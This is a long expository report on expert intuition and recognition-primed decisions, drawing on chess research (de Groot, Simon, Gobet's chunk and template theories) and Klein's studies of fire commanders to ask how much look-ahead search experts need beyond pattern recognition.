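# Expert intuition and recognition-primed decisions: planning by pattern recognition and selective look-ahead

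## The question and the concepts it needs

Expert intuition is the ability of an experienced person to see what to do in a familiar kind of situation without working it out step by step. Psychologists have studied it most closely in chess, where skill is easy to measure, and since the 1980s also in firefighting, military command and other work where people often have to act before they can compare alternatives. The usual explanation is that years of practice give the expert a large store of patterns (chess researchers call them chunks), and recognising one brings a suitable action to mind. Researchers still disagree about how much deliberate thinking ahead must be added to recognition to explain good decisions.

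A chess example comes from November 1938, when Adriaan de Groot, then a psychology student in Amsterdam, showed the world champion Alexander Alekhine an unfamiliar position and asked him to choose White's move while thinking aloud. De Groot (1978), in *Thought and Choice in Chess*, printed the record. Alekhine remarked that the position reminded him of a game between Botvinnik and Vidmar. Then he asked himself which moves were worth considering, named the capture of a central knight with his bishop, ran through Black's three ways of recapturing, and called the capture "the one enticing move". He looked at three other moves and came back to it. (De Groot had played the same capture himself in the 1936 game from which he took the position, and won.)

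For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed experienced fire officers about difficult incidents. One commander at a house fire had sent a crew inside with a hose to hit the seat of the fire. The interviewers pointed out that he could have sent the hose round the back and through a window, which might have been faster. He had never considered this, but he could immediately explain that it was usually wrong because water from the back drives the fire further into the house.

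Both men acted, or were ready to act, on their first idea. Alekhine checked his, but the commander said he did not. Even players of Alekhine's class do not always settle on their first idea. Paul Keres, given the same position, began with two other moves and at first dismissed the winning capture as "nothing special". These cases raise the question of whether reaching goals reliably in hard situations requires general search or can rely mostly on recognition.

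### What counts as search

Search means choosing an action by generating candidates, predicting where each leads and evaluating the results. Alekhine's record shows him doing this. He came up with four candidate moves, followed some of them through Black's replies, judged the resulting positions and chose a move.

The commander is harder to classify. He had one candidate and carried it out, yet he knew what the other course would have done to the fire. Someone had made that prediction long before, and he had learned the result along with the procedure. If old predictions counted as search, all practical knowledge would count as search and the question would be trivial. This report therefore uses "search" only for work that the decision maker does at the time of the decision.

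It helps to treat candidate generation, look-ahead, evaluation and the final choice separately, because a person or a program may be good at one and do very little of another. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, gave each its own category when they sorted 84 recent groups of chess studies by the stage of reasoning examined. They did not count good moves alone as evidence of look-ahead, because a player can also find a strong move by remembering it or guessing.

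General search is a procedure that works on many kinds of problem because it relies little on stored knowledge of any one of them. The standard example is minimax, which tries every legal move, every legal reply to each, and so on to a fixed depth. It scores the positions it reaches at that depth, then works backwards, assuming each player picks their best move. Given the rules of draughts and a way to score draughts positions, the same procedure plays draughts.

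Claude Shannon, whose 1950 paper founded computer chess, called this roughly uniform kind of search Type A. His Type B search, as Ciancarini and Pareschi recount, follows only the promising continuations. It is less general because it requires knowledge of what is promising in chess. Generality is therefore a matter of degree, and much of the argument about experts is over where they fall on this scale.

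A heuristic is a rule or learned tendency that usually gives a good answer with little effort but doesn't guarantee one. An example is "Hit the seat of the fire from inside", to which the commander listed exceptions: a house with nobody in it, a house not worth saving, or neighbouring buildings that an attack from inside would endanger. Heuristics can replace search, as they did for him, or be used within it to propose candidates, stop exploring a line early or score a position.

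Look-ahead means working out future states before acting, and its depth is the number of steps worked out. Chess players count a White move and a Black reply together as one move, so researchers measure depth in plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The grandmaster Reuben Fine, working on Alekhine's position, followed one rook move through ten plies, found no gain for White, and rejected it. He chose the bishop capture after examining much shorter lines.

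An option is an action open to the decision maker, whether or not he thinks of it. Options that went unconsidered matter in the fire study because Klein and colleagues defined a decision point as a moment when the officer could have taken another course, but the officers usually couldn't name one. The interviewers then asked what a novice might be foolish enough to try, and sometimes had to suggest the alternatives themselves. When people do consider several options, they can do so concurrently, by comparing them against each other, or serially, by accepting or rejecting each one before thinking of the next.

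### The cost of looking at everything

De Groot counted the legal moves in 350 positions, most of them from published master games, and estimated an average of about 32 over a whole game, with more in the middle. The usual round figure is 35. If every position offers b moves and the player looks d plies ahead, there are b^d different lines.

| Plies ahead | Lines with 35 moves per position | Lines with 3 candidates per position |
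|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 9 |
| 4 | 1,500,625 | 81 |
| 6 | 1,838,265,625 | 729 |

Six plies is three moves by each side, and 35^6 is already about 1.8 billion lines. A fast computer can search that many. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined hundreds of millions of positions per second, according to Gobet and Charness (2006) in *Expertise in Chess*. A person can't search even the 729 lines in the right-hand column in the time a game allows. Those lines contain 1,092 separate moves, and Gobet and Charness cite an estimate that moderately skilled players generate about four moves a minute in analysis. At that rate the small tree takes four and a half hours, while tournament players in de Groot's day had about three minutes per move on average. Masters are faster than moderately skilled players, but not ninety times faster, as they would need to be to search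 the tree in three minutes.

So an expert must do more than narrow each position to three or four plausible moves. He must also abandon most lines early and judge positions long before the game is over, because even with four candidates at every turn, a master game of average length (76 plies) has 4^76 continuations, roughly a 6 followed by 45 zeros. The search is feasible only if recognition helps him evaluate positions as well as find candidate moves. The risk of considering so few moves is that the best one may not be among them.

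Programmers can reduce the search without taking that risk by using alpha–beta pruning, which stops examining a move as soon as one reply proves it worse than a move already examined. It still returns the same answer as full minimax. In the best case it reduces the work to about the square root of the full tree, which for six plies means tens of thousands of lines instead of 1.8 billion. But the best case arises only when the program examines the strongest moves first, so even exhaustive search benefits from enough knowledge of chess to guess well which moves those are.

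Outside games, the calculation has no clear starting point. A commander at a fire has no list of legal moves, so nobody can say what b is. He has to construct his options before he can compare them, and a procedure for examining every option would first need a way to generate them.

### Three positions

One possible answer is that recognition alone is enough. The expert sees the situation, an action comes to mind, and what looks like deliberation adds little. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, came close to describing himself this way in Business Insider's *Chess champion Magnus Carlsen told us how he decides* when he said, "suddenly I make a move and I don't know why I did it". But he also said that he moves pieces around on a board in his head, so his account only partly supports this view. If recognition is enough, an expert with no time to look ahead should choose about as well as one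 with plenty, and so should a machine that maps each position directly to a move.

A second answer is that recognition is enough when combined with a little selective simulation. The expert recognizes an action that is probably good, then imagines carrying it out to look for ways it might fail. Klein's recognition-primed decision (RPD) model works this way. So does satisficing, which means taking the first option that is good enough, provided the decision maker has some check for what is good enough. If this answer is right, the first idea should usually be sound, and skipping the check should do noticeable harm in chess positions or fires where the familiar action has a hidden flaw. A chess trainer warns about such positions in ChessBase's *The Winning Academy 14*, arguing that intuition tends to fail in concrete tactical situations because they resemble past experience too little, and that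 players must calculate.

The remaining answer is that hard situations need general search. Its defenders can accept nearly everything above about ordinary expert work. They argue that a situation may be hard because experience suggests the wrong candidate actions, or none, and that a small simulation of a wrong candidate doesn't help. The decision maker then needs a way to generate and test actions that doesn't depend on having seen a similar situation before.

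The border between selective simulation and general search is not sharp. A player who examines fifty positions, all chosen by chess knowledge, is searching, but the procedure is not general. A useful test is to see how a procedure performs when the stored knowledge stops applying. A general procedure should become slower but still work, while a recognition-based one should no longer be able to find good options.

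### Ratings and the grading of moves

To test any of this, researchers need to know how strong a player is and how good a move is. Chess has an unusually good answer to the first. The Elo rating is a number for playing strength calculated from game results. In its common logistic form, a player rated R_A who meets an opponent rated R_B has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

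where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Equal ratings give 0.5, an advantage of 200 points gives about 0.76, and 400 points about 0.91. After each game the rating rises or falls in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected score. Gobet and Charness put masters at about 2200, international masters at about 2400, grandmasters at about 2500 and the world's best above 2800.

The formula uses only the difference between two players' ratings, so adding 300 points to everyone in a club would not change any prediction for games between its members. This is why a 2500 rating from an online server is not directly comparable to a 2500 rating from international tournaments, which matters for claims that a program plays "at grandmaster level". A rating also measures only results, and two players can reach 2500 by quite different kinds of thinking.

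To measure the quality of a single move, researchers now mostly use a chess engine, a program that searches far deeper than humans can and scores positions in hundredths of a pawn (centipawns). The engine scores the position after its own best move and after the player's move, and researchers take the difference. If White would be 1.5 pawns ahead after the best move but is only 0.3 ahead after the move played, that move lost 120 centipawns. A cruder method counts how often the player's move matches the engine's top-ranked move, but this penalises a player for picking an equally good alternative.

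A chess engine establishes which move is good but leaves open how the player found it, so using a searching machine to judge whether people need search is at most slightly circular. It does make "good" a stricter standard in the newer experiments than in the older ones. De Groot had no engines and relied on the agreement of experts. He counted a move as good if careful and convincing analysis could find none better, and he required that a master be able to finish the analysis without months of work.

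Firefighting has nothing comparable. Klein and colleagues said they were studying how the officers decided, not whether they decided correctly, and they found some errors of judgement. Their interviews can't show that the first option was the best one, or even that it was always a good one.

### What each kind of evidence can decide

Memory experiments can establish whether experts have the stored patterns that recognition requires, but not whether they use those patterns to choose a move. Experiments in which participants report the first option that comes to mind give more direct evidence, because researchers can grade that option before deliberation has improved it.

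Players may look ahead more than they report, so the look-ahead in think-aloud records is best read as a minimum. Fine raised this objection to de Groot in person, suggesting that a master makes many rapid calculations that he has no time to report or even remember. De Groot answered that he believed players who flatly denied having looked at a move. But he conceded that what a master seems to see at once might rest on such calculations, and he thought it hard, perhaps impossible, to tell immediate perception from rapid calculation.

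Interviews can cover decisions that no laboratory could stage, made in seconds with lives at risk. But they have the same weakness in a worse form, because the officer is reconstructing his thoughts months or years later. Klein and colleagues tried to guard against hearing what they hoped to hear by first probing for deliberate comparison of options, and they turned to other descriptions only when they couldn't get one. This protects against leading questions but can't recover thoughts the officer never noticed having.

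Planning trials, in which staffs produce plans by different methods, can show whether comparing several options is worth the time it takes. Chess networks that pick a move without a search procedure indicate how strong recognition can be in principle, but they don't show how people think. Cases in which experts failed or faced something new are few and hard to compare, but they are the only evidence from outside the experts' experience, where the argument for general search is strongest.

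## Simon's theory that intuition is recognition

Herbert Simon, an American economist and psychologist, is the main source of the idea that expert intuition is recognition. With the computer scientist Allen Newell, he is also a main source of the idea that people solve problems by searching. He saw recognition and search as compatible ways of coping with how little a person can attend to and work out at once.

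### Limited attention and good-enough choices

Simon, in *What Is an "Explanation" of Behavior?* (1992), illustrated the limit with a formula for short-term memory, the small store that holds whatever a person has in mind at the moment. Its contents fade after about two seconds unless the person rehearses them. Retrieving a familiar chunk, such as a word or a stock phrase, takes about 300 milliseconds, and pronouncing it takes about 80 milliseconds per syllable. The longest string that a person can keep in mind therefore satisfies

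2,000 = 300C + 80S,

where C is the number of chunks and S the total number of syllables. Six unrelated one-syllable words would need 2,280 milliseconds, which is slightly too long. The same six syllables learned as two familiar phrases need only 1,080. Learning the phrases leaves the store as small as it was, but more now fits into it.

Someone with so little working space can't compare every possible action. Simon's answer, from a 1955 paper on rational choice, was satisficing. The decision maker considers options a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on in the order they come to mind, and takes the first aᵢ for which v(aᵢ) ≥ A. Here v(aᵢ) is the value he puts on option aᵢ, and A is his aspiration level, the value an option must reach to be good enough. He may raise A when good options turn up easily and lower it when none appear.

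Simon thought this was necessary because people can rarely find the best option. In most real decisions, he argued in 1992, people have to invent their options, and they have several conflicting goals, such as speed and accuracy, with no agreed way to trade one against another. He thought true optimisation was possible only in very simple cases, like choosing between a $10 bill and a $1 bill, or in problems with a convenient mathematical structure.

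Satisficing saves more work when the first options that come to mind are good. If each option independently has the same chance p of being good enough, the decision maker will examine 1/p options on average. That is 20 options if p is 1/20, but only 1.25 if p is 4/5. Satisficing explains why people stop searching early, but Simon needed recognition to explain why an expert's early ideas are so often good.

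### How recognition produces an answer

Simon concluded in 1992 that intuition "is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." His example is a woman in Singapore who is telling two friends about a new recipe when one of them asks how long the dish should stay in the oven. She answers at once, then adds that she has no systematic rules for such things and just uses her intuition, which comes from experience. Simon thought this was a fair summary of the research on experts. A cue in the situation gives her access to information in memory, and that information contains the answer.

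An expert can't explain how she reached an answer by intuition, but Simon saw nothing special in that. People recognise a friend's face without knowing which features they used, and they can't describe the face well enough for a stranger to pick the friend out. They know they have recognised someone, and they can then recall what they know about him, but they aren't aware of the process of recognition.

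Simon made this theory precise using productions, which are rules of the form "if this condition holds, do this". For example, when a doctor notices certain symptoms, one production brings up a diagnosis. The diagnosis then satisfies the condition of another production, which brings up the usual treatment. A condition can include a goal as well as a cue, so the same cue can lead to different actions depending on what the person is trying to do. Simon compared the collection of productions to an encyclopedia with an index.

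Gobet (1998), in *Expert Memory*, connected these rules to the chunks studied in chess research. Each familiar chunk in long-term memory can be the condition of a production, so that recognising a group of pieces suggests a move. The expert finds the right chunk through a discrimination net, a branching series of tests on perceived features, and the theory allows about 10 milliseconds per test. If every test halved the remaining possibilities, sixteen tests could distinguish about 65,000 patterns in 160 milliseconds. Real nets would not divide the patterns so evenly, but the calculation shows why even a very large memory can be quick to use.

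In 1987, writing about managers, Simon had described intuition as analysis "frozen into habit and into the capacity for rapid response through recognition". This adds the claim that the patterns come from earlier analysis, which fits what the fire commander knew about spraying water from the back of a house. But an expert can also learn a pattern without analysing it, by copying a teacher or by seeing it many times, so the habit may reflect somebody else's analysis or none at all.

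Simon thought that experts analyse as well as recognise. A chess master playing many weak opponents at once moves quickly, with hardly any look-ahead, mostly by spotting the weaknesses they create. In a tournament the same master does a good deal of analysis. According to Simon, the fast play is weaker, "but only a little weaker". He gave no figure there for the difference, which matters because it measures how much the analysis contributes.

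### The same author's theory of search

Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount that Newell had studied with George Pólya, a mathematician who worked on heuristics for solving mathematical problems. Newell and Simon's theory describes problem solving as movement through a problem space, made up of the situations a person could reach and the moves between them. Heuristics determine which parts of that space the person looks at.

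MATER, which Simon wrote with George Baylor in the mid-1960s, shows how much a chess program can do with a few heuristics. It searched only for forced checkmates. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Mater*, the first version considered only checking moves for the attacking side. It first examined the checks that left the opponent the fewest legal replies, and it ignored any check that left more than four. It followed a line only as long as the number of replies kept falling. To find the hardest mates it solved, it examined about 100 positions, which took about three minutes on an IBM 7090.

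Simon and his son Peter had already tried the method by hand in 1962. Newell and Simon (1964), in *An Example of Human Chess Play in Light of Chess Playing Programs*, reported that it found a mate eight moves deep, in a game of Edward Lasker's, after examining only 52 branches. With 30 legal moves per position, the full tree to that depth has about 4 × 10²³ lines. But the hand version solved only 52 of the 129 mating positions in a textbook chapter by Reuben Fine. A method that considers only checks will miss any mate that starts with a quiet move, so MATER's second version added moves that threaten mate in one. MATER is a very specialised heuristic search, whose few rules contain knowledge about checkmate and would be useless for anything else in chess. Building it into a complete chess program made no measurable difference to that program's strength.

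Newell and Simon's 1964 paper also examined a human search in detail. They gave a college chess club player of moderate strength the position that Alekhine had analysed for de Groot, and recorded him thinking aloud for almost 17 minutes. He considered 64 positions, including the one on the board. He followed a single line forward, usually without looking at alternatives, then went back to the actual position and started again, whereas most chess programs of the period worked through one branch completely before turning to the next. He began 23 lines this way, but with only eight different first moves, because he kept returning to the same ones and exploring them further.

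This is the progressive deepening that de Groot had described, and Newell and Simon explained why it suits a small memory. The player imagines only one position at a time, and he can remember it by how it differs from the board in front of him. If he loses track, he abandons the line and has wasted only that attempt. A program that explores branch by branch has to remember every position along the current line so that it can go back to them.

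In 43 of the 53 positions where the player came up with something new, he mentioned exactly one move, so he was not choosing his imagined moves by trying out legal ones. Newell and Simon proposed about twenty simple rules to account for these moves, such as recapturing when the opponent captures and moving a piece away when a less valuable one attacks it. They summarised the scheme as "Behavior directly follows recognition." The rules gave a reasonably good account of 39 of the 53 positions and a doubtful one of the other 14.

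The record also shows the player using a more general method. He noticed that a bishop and queen on certain squares near Black's king would give checkmate. He asked how to get them there, found that a black bishop was in the way, and looked for a means of removing it. Working back from a goal to the obstacles in its way is called means–ends analysis, and people also use it on problems unrelated to chess. The player found the goal by recognition but had to search for a way to reach it. He didn't find one, so he went back to the capture he had been considering.

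### One position, four uses of recognition

In Simon's theory, the cue for a production can be imagined as well as real, so an expert can recognise something in a position he imagines six plies ahead. This makes recognition and search hard to separate in practice. The club player used recognition in four different ways during the 17 minutes.

Recognition replaced some of the player's search. Before considering any move, he remarked that Black's queen was threatening one of his pawns. A beginner might have to try the queen's moves one by one to discover this, but this player saw it without searching. Newell and Simon distinguished such perceived relations from moves that the player considered. They noted that the dividing line depends on the person, since a beginner has to search for forks (attacks on two pieces at once) that a better player sees immediately.

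Recognition also gave the player his candidate moves. He thought of taking Black's central knight with his bishop, and considered Black's recaptures with a bishop or a pawn. He left out a recapture with Black's other knight because he mistakenly believed that it was pinned, meaning that it couldn't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it. This false recognition kept an important reply out of his search until he noticed the mistake several minutes later, as he searched further. He then tried the knight recapture at another point in the exchange and decided that the whole idea would gain him nothing. Only further analysis convinced him that Black would lose material by recapturing that way at the start.

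At the end of a line, he judged the position by recognising a single feature, such as an isolated pawn (one with no friendly pawn beside it to protect it) or a piece won for a pawn. Chess programs of the time added up many weighted features, but he never balanced an advantage of one kind against a disadvantage of another. His evaluations were therefore quick but crude.

Recognition also helped him decide when to stop. He continued a line while the balance stayed the same and usually ended it when one side had a clear gain that the other couldn't immediately answer. About five minutes in, when the bishop capture already looked good, he checked for alternatives and considered some much poorer moves. He seems to have lowered his aspiration level to see everything available. He finally chose the bishop capture after picturing a pawn attack that "should lead to an easy win". Newell and Simon could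 not state a rule for why he ended the whole analysis there.

Four of the five grandmasters who analysed the position for de Groot chose the same capture. It is so strong because a black bishop lacks secure protection and a knight move forks Black's queen and rook, but the club player apparently never saw either. A stronger player who recognised both might choose the capture almost entirely by recognition, with hardly any search. He would still be taking a risk if he didn't check, since Keres's first impression of the same capture was wrong.

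### The Dreyfus brothers' objection

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an operations researcher, argued in the 1980s that Simon's picture describes a competent performer but not an expert. They said that beginners apply rules to features they have been taught to pick out, but stop doing this with enough experience. An expert sees the whole situation as similar to earlier ones and responds without breaking it into parts or consulting rules, even unconsciously. If so, even a very large store of patterns linked to actions by if–then rules could not explain expertise.

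According to Dr. Dobb's, MacHack, a chess program written at MIT in the late 1960s, became notorious for beating Hubert Dreyfus. Its win has no bearing on how human experts think.

A better reply is that Simon's theory predicts the feeling of seeing a situation whole, with no awareness of features or rules, because people aren't aware of their own recognition process. When somebody recognises a friend, they also seem to take in the face all at once, yet their visual system must have used something about it. So we can't use the expert's experience to decide between the two views. Gobet and Charness describe an experiment in which Reingold and colleagues showed players a small section of a chessboard with two attacking pieces. A hint about which piece to attend to made less skilled players respond faster but didn't help experts, who apparently took in both attacks at once. If experts take in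 many such relations together, a position could feel like a single whole even though the mind is processing separate parts.

Simon also answered a related group of critics, who held that skilled action is a direct response to the surroundings and that programs working with internal symbols can't capture it. He pointed to programs that solve the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. Some plan the solution internally and others react to the disks' current positions, but both kinds work with symbols. Symbolic systems can therefore produce both kinds of behaviour, though people may not produce it in the same way. Newell and Simon had acknowledged this limit in 1964, when they said that a model of their player could be shown to be sufficient but not necessary.

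The Dreyfuses seem to have been right that small groups of pieces are not enough. Masters who think aloud refer to larger structures than the chunks in Simon's original theory, which is one reason Gobet and Simon revised it. Their template theory adds large patterns, each specific to a type of position, with a fixed core and open slots. A template is closer to what the Dreyfuses meant by a whole situation, but it is still a stored pattern that develops from smaller ones, and Gobet's discrimination net still finds it by testing features.

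Their objection is stronger outside chess. On a chessboard the pieces and squares determine the basic features, so a theorist can write down the tests. At a fire, what counts as a feature may depend on what kind of fire it is, which is what the commander is trying to recognise. Simon's theory assumes that some set of features would work there too, but the success of a chess model doesn't show that such a set exists.

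### Whether the claim can be tested

Simon first described intuition as a quick answer whose reasoning the expert can't report, and then said it was "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", which can sound like a definition. If the only sign of recognition is that the answer was quick and the expert can't explain it, the theory can't be shown to be wrong. It needs independent evidence that the expert had a suitable pattern in memory and used it.

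Newell and Simon ran into this problem with their own rules. They admitted that one could argue either that the club player had a stored response for each move he produced or that he had quickly worked the move out by some more general method. They preferred the first explanation when the move appeared immediately and without signs of problem solving. They also wrote the rules after studying the record that the rules were meant to explain, and their only safeguard was to require that the rules be common chess knowledge. The rules' fit to the record is therefore encouraging, but it is not a test of them.

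Gobet's version of the chunking theory is easier to refute because it contains numbers. In this version, short-term memory holds about seven chunks, and learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds. A player who has seen a position for only a few seconds should therefore forget most of it if another task immediately fills his short-term memory. Neil Charness found in 1976 that such a task did little harm to recall. This result counted against the theory and was among those that led to templates, whose slots a player can fill quickly. The revision did not change the claim that intuition is recognition, which suggests that the claim is much less specific than any particular model of how recognition works.

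The most serious rival to Simon's theory is Fine's suggestion that apparent intuition is very fast calculation. If Fine is right, cutting a player's time to a few seconds should make his choices much worse, even in familiar positions. If Simon is right, the time limit should do little harm, but the player should do much worse in positions that lack the usual patterns. The strongest evidence against Simon's theory would be an expert who chooses quickly and well in such positions and can't say how.

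Such a test is much harder to run in other occupations. *The central role of memory in expert management intuition* extends the template theory from chess to managers, but researchers have no archive of management situations that they could use to work out in advance what a manager should recognise. A researcher who looks for the cue only after hearing the decision will always find one. To test the theory, the researcher would have to start from a manager's past experience and predict which new situations she will judge well and which she will misjudge.

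## Memory experiments: what chess masters recognise

Published chess games show which arrangements of pieces strong players meet often, so an experimenter can pick a typical position or build an untypical one and see how much the difference matters. The usual task comes from de Groot, who showed players an unfamiliar position for about five seconds, took it away and asked them to rebuild it. His grandmasters and masters put back about 23 or 24 of 25 pieces, and players below master level did much worse. He had found no difference nearly as large in how players searched for a move.

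### Five seconds at the board

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon repeated the task with three players: the master Hans Berliner, a Class A player (two grades below master in the American system) and a beginner. Each player saw a position for five seconds and then placed whatever he remembered on an empty board, taking as long as he liked. Some positions came from the middle of real games and some from endgames. For comparison, Chase and Simon also scattered the pieces of real positions over the board at random.

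Three players is a very small sample, and Berliner was out of practice. Gobet and Simon (1998), in *Expert Chess Memory*, later tested 26 players on a computer. The table shows roughly how many of the 25 or so pieces players put on the right square.

| Study | Player | Real middle-game position | Random position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chase and Simon | Master | 16 | 2 |
| | Class A | 8 | 2.5 |
| | Beginner | 4 | 3 |
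| Gobet and Simon | Masters | 23 | 5 |
| | Experts (one grade below master) | 14 | 3 |
| | Class A | 8 | 3 |

Chess masters remember far more of a real position than weaker players do, but they lose nearly all of this advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Their advantage must therefore depend on something in real positions that is missing from random ones, not simply on better memory in general.

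Berliner's score of 16 pieces is low compared with those of de Groot's masters. He complained that some positions looked "unreasonable", and that he couldn't get the sense of a position in the middle of an exchange. Chase and Simon therefore tested all three players again on nine calmer positions from a book of puzzles, and Berliner's score rose from 62% to 81%. He recognised the games behind four of the nine within a second, but recalled those four only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%), so his memory didn't depend on knowing the particular game.

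Part of any player's score comes from guessing. De Groot had calculated that a person who ignored the board and always set up the average master position would get more than 44% of the pieces right. The Class A player's 49% on the puzzle positions is barely above that, but Berliner scored 81%, so he must have taken in a good deal about the particular position.

### Where one chunk ends and the next begins

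Chase and Simon thought that Berliner was remembering familiar groups of pieces, or chunks, and they needed a way to find these without asking him. In a second task, the player copied a position that stayed in view on a board to his left. He had to turn his head to look at it, and they assumed that he picked up one chunk per glance. The pieces he placed after a single glance usually followed each other within two seconds. When he looked back between two pieces, the gap averaged about three seconds.

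They then applied the two-second limit to the recall task, treating any longer pause as the start of a new chunk. To check this, they examined whether successive pieces were related in any of five ways: one attacked the other, one defended the other, they stood on adjacent squares, they had the same colour, or they were the same type of piece. If long pauses did not mark new chunks, successive pieces should be related as often after a long pause as after a short one.

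About 32% of all possible pairs of pieces had none of the five relations. Such pairs made up only 3% of those that players recalled in quick succession, but 26% of those separated by a long pause. The figures were similar in the copying task, at 3% within a glance and 20% between glances. Since the two tasks define a chunk in different ways, their agreement is good evidence that the chunks are real. Gobet and Simon's larger study also supported the two-second limit. After subtracting the time needed to move the mouse, they found that about 80% of the gaps within a glance were shorter than two seconds, compared with only 1% of the gaps between glances.

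Sixty of the 77 chunks that Chase and Simon identified for Berliner were ordinary: pawn chains, castled kings with their surrounding pieces, or clusters of pieces of one colour. He also grouped pieces that were converging on the enemy king, even when they stood far apart.

If all players have the same short-term memory capacity, a master should recall larger chunks than weaker players, but no more of them. Berliner's first chunk in the middle-game positions was larger, averaging 3.8 pieces against 2.6 for the Class A player and 2.4 for the beginner. Contrary to this prediction, he also recalled more chunks, 7.7 per position against 5.7 and 5.3. Chase and Simon suggested that he might be organising his chunks into larger groups, or filling in part of the board from his general knowledge of such positions.

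### The estimate of 50,000 chunks

In 1973, Simon and Kevin Gilmartin published a computer program called MAPP, which recognised stored patterns on a board, kept labels for a few of them in a small short-term memory, and used the labels to rebuild the position. It recalled about as many pieces as a Class A player. Simon and Gilmartin extrapolated that it would need 10,000 to 100,000 patterns to match a master. This is the best-known estimate in the research, and later writers usually give it as 50,000, roughly the number of words a college-educated person knows.

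The range is wide for a good reason. In later simulations, Gobet and Simon found that recall rises with the logarithm of the number of chunks,

recall = a + b log N,

where N is the number of chunks and a and b are constants. Each tenfold increase in N therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Suppose that it adds 20. Then an error of only six points in measuring a master's recall would double or halve the estimate of N. Recall scores can give the order of magnitude at best.

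Dennis Holding, a psychologist who became the chunking theory's most persistent critic, thought that even the order of magnitude of the estimated number of chunks was wrong. A white king on g1 behind pawns on f2, g2 and h2 is a very common arrangement. Black can have the same one on the other side of the board, and both players can have its mirror image on the queen's side. MAPP's method counts these as four chunks. Holding argued that a player could store the relations between the pieces once and recognise them anywhere, in which case about 2,500 chunks might be enough.

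Pertti Saariluoma tested this by cutting positions into quarters. When he swapped two quarters of a board, players remembered the unmoved quarters well but recalled the moved ones worse than random positions. Because players might have ignored the parts that looked odd, he also made boards from quarters of four different games, leaving each quarter in its original place. Players recalled these about as well as real positions. Recall apparently depended more on groups of pieces standing on their usual squares than on the whole position making sense.

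### Mirrored boards and the CHREST program

Moving a quarter of the board also breaks up relations between its pieces and the rest. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, avoided this by reflecting whole positions. One reflection swaps White's and Black's arrangements, another swaps left and right, and a third does both. Every attack and defence survives, but the pieces stand on different squares. If Holding was right, players should recall the original and all three reflections equally well.

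Gobet and Simon first worked out what to expect if chunks include locations, using a simplified version of CHREST, a program that models chess players' perception and memory.

1. They gave the program several thousand positions from grandmaster games. In each one it picked 20 squares at random and took in the pieces within two squares of each.
2. It sorted each group of pieces through a discrimination net, the branching series of tests described earlier. When it met a new pattern, it added a node to the net. A node records exact squares, for example pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a king on g1 and a knight on f3.
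3. At intervals, they stopped the learning and tested the program on 50 new positions, each in all four versions. It again looked at 20 squares, about as many as a person looks at in five seconds.
4. It sorted what it found through the net and retrieved any patterns it already knew.
5. They counted a piece as recalled if at least one of these patterns had it on the correct square. Wrong placements cost nothing.

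They repeated the test as the net grew to 70,000 nodes, then gave the same task to 25 players. None reported noticing how the positions had been altered. The table gives the percentage of pieces recalled.

| | Original, or sides exchanged | Left and right exchanged, with or without sides |
|---|---|---|
| Masters | 77.3 | 62.9 |
| Experts | 49.7 | 38.6 |
| Class A players | 34.5 | 27.5 |
| CHREST, average over all net sizes | 64.3 | 52.9 |

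Players at every level recalled about a fifth less when left and right were swapped, and the program's recall fell by slightly less than that. Swapping White and Black made little difference to either. This makes sense because kings castle on White's right far more often than on the left, whereas Black's usual arrangements look much like White's.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that players store only relations, but players may still use both kinds of chunk, as Gobet and Simon accepted. It supports the figure of 50,000 only indirectly, because it removes Holding's main reason for a much smaller number without providing a new count. The program was scored too generously to compare its percentages directly with people's, so a net that scores as well as a master need not be the same size as a master's memory.

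### Three corrections to the original theory

Stronger chess players recall even random positions slightly better than weaker ones, though textbooks long reported that experts lose their whole advantage on random material. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments with short exposures. The strongest group did better than the weakest in 12 of them, which would happen by chance less than once in 500 times. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, which had three players. The advantage is about one extra piece for every 400 Elo points, compared with about five on real positions, and most of the individual experiments had too few players to detect it.

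Masters probably recall more of a random board because it contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and they know more patterns to spot. More guessing does not explain the difference, since masters put no more pieces on wrong squares than weaker players did in the experiments where Gobet and Simon could check. CHREST's recall of random boards also rose, to about 23%, as its net grew. The advantage on random boards favours chunks over theories in which masters remember positions by understanding their plans and strategy, because a random board has none. In *The Role of Constraints in Expert Memory*, Gobet and Waters tested 36 players and also found an effect of skill on randomised boards. This counted against a rival theory that ties experts' recall to the features of a position that matter for their goals.

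A more serious problem for the original theory was that masters seemed to remember too much. The theory had trouble explaining Charness's finding about distracting tasks, and also how much players recalled from several boards shown one after another, which Gobet and Simon took up in *Templates in Chess Memory* (1996). Berliner had used nearly eight chunks for one middle-game position, which should have left no room for a second. Yet strong players recalled more pieces from a series of boards than seven chunks of the original size could hold.

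Template theory answers both objections. A template usually comes from a common opening and has a core of about a dozen pieces. When a master looks at a new position, he recognises a few chunks, which remind him of the template, and he fills its slots with another three or four groups of pieces. Because the template is already in long-term memory, a distracting task can't easily erase what he adds to it. Learning a template may take hours, so Gobet and Simon expected masters to have several thousand and Class A players to have few.

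If this is right, masters should recall much larger units than Berliner did. Gobet and Simon suspected that Chase and Simon had missed these larger units because their players picked up several pieces at once, and a hand holds only four or five. Gobet and Clarkson tested this in *Chunks in expert memory* by having the same 12 players reconstruct positions on both a physical board and a computer. The largest chunk in the four masters' recall of a game position was typically 7.5 pieces on the physical board and 14.8 on the computer, where players placed each piece separately with a mouse. Players also recalled fewer than three chunks per position on the computer, which agrees with the template theory's assumption that visual short-term memory holds three.

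The figure of 15 pieces may be too high. On random boards the masters' largest chunk also doubled, from about 3.3 pieces with a physical board to 6.7 on the computer, and those boards can't contain many familiar patterns of six or seven pieces. Perhaps players were recalling the next group while they moved the mouse, so no pause marked the end of a chunk. Masters probably use larger chunks than in the original theory, but the measured size depends partly on the equipment.

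### From remembering a position to choosing a move

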